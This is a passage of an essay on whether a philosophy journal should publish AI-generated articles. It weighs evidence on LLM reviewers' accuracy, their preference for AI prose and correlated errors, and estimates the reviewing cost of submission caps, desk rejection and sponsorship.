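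*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer to philosophy. It compares LLMs' ratings of philosophical arguments with those of one human expert, Emery Cooper, by checking whether the LLMs ranked pairs of arguments in the same order as Cooper did. Newer and larger LLMs usually did better. For instance, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. Worked examples that encouraged the LLMs to reason more thoroughly prevented some failures. Later LLMs have presumably improved further. But agreement with one expert is a limited test, because experts in philosophy often disagree about whether an argument is good.

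The researchers had considered that a more capable LLM might judge arguments worse if its developers had trained it to please its users, or trained it for safety in a way that made it less willing to question widely accepted ideas. The overall ranking gave no sign that either effect was large enough to cancel out the gain in ability. The second effect still deserves a separate check at the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, because an LLM could rate arguments about decision theory very well and still mark down a careful argument because its conclusion is offensive. The editors could test for this by giving the LLM equally strong arguments for and against the same controversial claim.

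An LLM's competence also varies with the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites earlier research showing that LLMs are very good at sorting answers into categories and assessing structured text. Panels of people frequently judge the overall quality of an academic essay better than an LLM that has seen no examples. An editor might therefore get more from asking an AI reviewer whether an article answers a particular objection than from asking whether to publish it.

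*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) raises the related possibility that LLMs scoring research respond to superficial signs of good work, such as a section on the study's limitations, instead of judging the work itself. A philosophy article usually has similar signs, such as an early thesis, numbered premises and replies to objections near the end. An LLM can supply all of these even when the argument is weak, so an AI reviewer that relied on them would approve too many AI-generated articles.

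### AI reviewers and AI prose

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether LLMs favour LLM writing. The researchers took high-quality academic papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and had LLMs write a replacement of about the same length. An LLM judge then compared the replacement with the original. It preferred the replacement in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which LLM wrote it and how the researchers set up the judge.

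The researchers assume that a good judge should usually prefer the expert's version. That is reasonable for papers chosen for their quality, although some of the replacements may have been better. If the assumption is roughly right, an AI reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of quality for an AI-generated article than for a human-written one. Singer's condition would then be easiest to satisfy when editors most need an independent check.

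The bias does not seem to be permanent. When the researchers used high-quality human-written sections to improve the judge's scoring criteria, the judge scored the human versions higher on papers they hadn't used in the adjustment. But they had selected criteria that favoured human writing, so the reversal doesn't show that the new judge recognises good arguments. A journal that tried this should also include poor human papers and, once it has some, good AI-generated ones. Otherwise the judge might become biased against AI prose instead.

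Using several AI reviewers would help less than one might expect, because their judgments may not be independent. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had LLMs assess debates by the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which are rules he thought cooperative speakers follow, such as saying only what they have evidence for. The leading LLMs often agreed strongly, partly because some belonged to the same family and had similar training data. Estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the competition's official results. The gap was largest for Quality, the maxim about truth and evidence, which matters most in judging an argument.

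A standard formula shows how much information is lost when reviewers' errors are correlated. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average score is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.6, three AI reviewers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. An editor who received three favourable reports would have less than half the evidence she seemed to have. She could get better evidence by choosing LLMs from different developers, and by avoiding the one that wrote the article if the contributor says which it was.

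AI reviewers are most useful when they find something specific. If one reports that an article attributes to John Rawls a view he rejected, the editor can check Rawls's book without knowing how reliable the LLM is in general or whether it is biased towards AI prose. A bare recommendation to accept gives her nothing to check. An editor who wanted help applying Singer's standard could therefore ask AI reviewers to list possible faults and leave the verdict to people.

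Singer's condition gives AI reviewers a larger part than that, since it requires them and the human reviewers to agree. If this means all must approve, one AI reviewer could block an article that every human reviewer admired. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* doesn't require an AI reviewer's approval for human-written articles, so the same text could pass under a person's name and fail under an LLM's. To treat identical texts alike, as the argument from quality implies it should, the journal would have to send every submission to AI reviewers.

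### Rules for AI reviewing

Journals mostly worry that reviewers will secretly let an LLM do their work. A commenter on Daily Nous joked that a referee who suspects a paper is AI-written should have another LLM write the report. The philosopher Graham Harman replied that journals now often make reviewers promise not to use LLMs for this. The promise has limits, and Weinberg lists AI-written referee reports among the changes that philosophers have already seen.

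In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an academic describes receiving reviews that appeared to be AI-written while guest-editing a journal. Asked what to do, the chief editor said to treat them as genuine as long as the reviewers had not ticked a box saying that they had used AI. The guest editor refused to reject the paper on the basis of those reviews and stood down, expecting a replacement to use them anyway.

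Under Singer's proposal, by contrast, the editors would know which reviews came from AI. They could choose the LLM, write its instructions and compare its report with the human ones. But if a human reviewer also passes the article to an LLM, the journal gets two AI opinions, one of them under a person's name, and any agreement between them will look more significant than it is. Editors who openly use AI review therefore have an extra reason to make sure the human reviewers have read the article themselves.

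The former guest editor also argues that AI reviews will make research more uniform, because they repeatedly recommend the same structure, theoretical framework and methods. The editor infers this from limited experience in a field that uses economic statistics. If the same were true of philosophy, it would be a serious problem for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, since authors might remove whatever was unusual about their papers to satisfy such a reviewer.

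### More submissions than reviewers

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the judges a fixed set of papers, but real editors can't control how many arrive. Udo Schuklenk has described authors who send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week, and Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* describes a jump in submissions at *Organization Science* that strained its reviewers.

*The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* quotes the political scientist Andy Hall's prediction that a single academic will be able to write thousands of empirical papers a year. The next day Hall posted a paper that he had written almost entirely with Claude Code, an AI tool for programming. The essay calls hundreds a year more plausible than thousands, and predicts that the papers will be methodologically sound but mostly not very interesting. A philosopher doesn't have to collect data, so she could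 presumably produce even more.

Sound but dull papers would be harder for editors to handle than bad ones. An editor can reject nonsense in five minutes, but she may need a specialist to decide that a competent paper adds too little to the literature on promises. Anna Wexler, the bioethics editor, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" although the underlying argument "isn't quite there". This sheen matters most at desk rejection, when an editor has little time to examine the argument.

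Easwaran is more confident about this stage. He told Daily Nous that he doesn't think anything truly AI-authored gets past his initial reading, and that a paper that looks real throughout and argues for a point almost certainly has a person thinking about the project. Jade Schiff doubted that this would remain true as AI improves. If she is right, editors will have to send more papers to referees because they won't be able to tell from a first reading which ones merit review.

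Referees have already begun to resent reviewing papers that seem AI-written. An associate professor told the site that a journal had sent a paper for review that seemed mostly or entirely AI-written. The editor was less sure, so the professor had to write comments for an author who might not exist. One commenter suggested recommending rejection but withholding comments, so that nobody could feed them into the LLM to produce the next version. That would be unfair to a human author whom the referee had wrongly suspected, but it is understandable. A referee may spend six hours on a report that a contributor with an LLM can use to produce a new draft within minutes and send to another journal.

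Other fields have tried limiting what each person may submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, announced a cap of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October 2026, which it called a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The total might have been higher without the cap, but the cap does not limit how many people can submit.

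The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar experience. For the 2027 conference they limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. Their programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous conferences had drawn about 800. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* could not copy most of these rules, because publishing an author's name or video would defeat the purpose of a pseudonym.

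Singer asks what editors should do with a good article once reviewers have approved it. Editors also need to know how many other articles the reviewers would have to read to find it. Singer's essay does not address the number of submissions, apart from his worry that somebody might submit many versions of one paper to get past the detector.

### The cost of finding a good article

Suppose a journal gets two reports on every paper. If 100 submissions by people yield 10 published articles, reviewers write 200 reports, or 20 per published article. If the journal also reviews 100 AI-generated submissions and publishes two, reviewers write another 200 reports, or 100 per published article. The average across all 12 published articles is about 33 reports, which doesn't show how many more the AI-generated ones required.

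The journal may not be able to get another 200 reports. If its reviewers still write only 200 in total and the editors choose papers at random, the journal can review about 50 papers from each group. It will then publish about five human articles and one AI-generated one, six in all instead of ten. By the standard of Singer's first premise, the journal will have done worse, even though every article it published deserved publication. The AI-generated article would have to be far better than the human ones to make up for publishing four fewer articles.

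Editors would not choose at random. The table shows, again with invented numbers, how different filters would change the cost of the AI-generated articles.

| Filter for 100 AI-generated submissions | Sent to reviewers | Reports | Articles published | Reports per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Editors desk-reject 70 and keep both good ones | 30 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Editors desk-reject 70, including one good one | 30 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
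| Cap of 20, chosen at random | 20 | 40 | 0.4 on average | 100 |
| Sponsors hold back 80 and keep both good ones | 20 | 40 | 2 | 20 |

Desk rejection spares reviewers a great deal of work if editors are good at it. The *Organization Science* figures that Cal Newport gives allow a more realistic estimate than the invented example, in which an AI-heavy article took five times as much reviewing as any other. If every paper that survived the first reading received two reports, the journal needed about 19 reports for each AI-heavy article it accepted and about 9 for each of the others, or roughly twice as many. But desk rejection also takes editors' time. At half an hour per paper, reading 100 submissions to find two articles takes 25 hours per article, compared with 5 hours if there are ten to find.

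A cap on submissions protects reviewers by reducing the total from 200 reports to 40, but it doesn't reduce the reviewing needed to find each good article unless contributors send only their best work. A cap on each contributor encourages this more than a cap on the journal's total, which might instead encourage people to submit early, before the places run out.

Under sponsorship, the first person to read an article carefully is someone who has chosen to vouch for it. In the table, this reduces the number of referee reports per article to the level for human work, but only because the sponsors hold back 80 papers and make no mistakes. If they let 50 through, the number rises to 50 reports per article. Sponsoring also takes time, but that work falls on people who want the article published, not on referees who never asked to see it. Sponsors would have a reason to be strict if the journal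 stopped accepting papers from those who repeatedly vouched for bad ones.

Editors would still have some of this work under a ban. Easwaran did not invite the dozen papers he received, and editors who forbid AI-generated articles still have to read enough of each submission to judge whether AI might have written it. Singer's policy would add the work of handling the extra papers it attracts, minus any time that honest declarations save. Editors also have to know which papers are AI-generated before they can put them in a separate queue, limit their number or require a sponsor.

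But each of these restrictions gives contributors a reason to lie. Someone who learns in March that the places for AI-generated articles are full until January could claim to have written the paper and have it reviewed at once. The editors would do better to keep the separate queue short and require a sponsor instead of imposing a long delay.

The editors could start with a trial of 20 sponsored articles in a year, which would require 40 reports. If two passed, each accepted article would have taken 20 reports, the same as for human articles in the example. If none passed, the editors should be slow to conclude that AI-generated articles are not worth reviewing, because even if one in ten were good enough, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that all 20 would fail.
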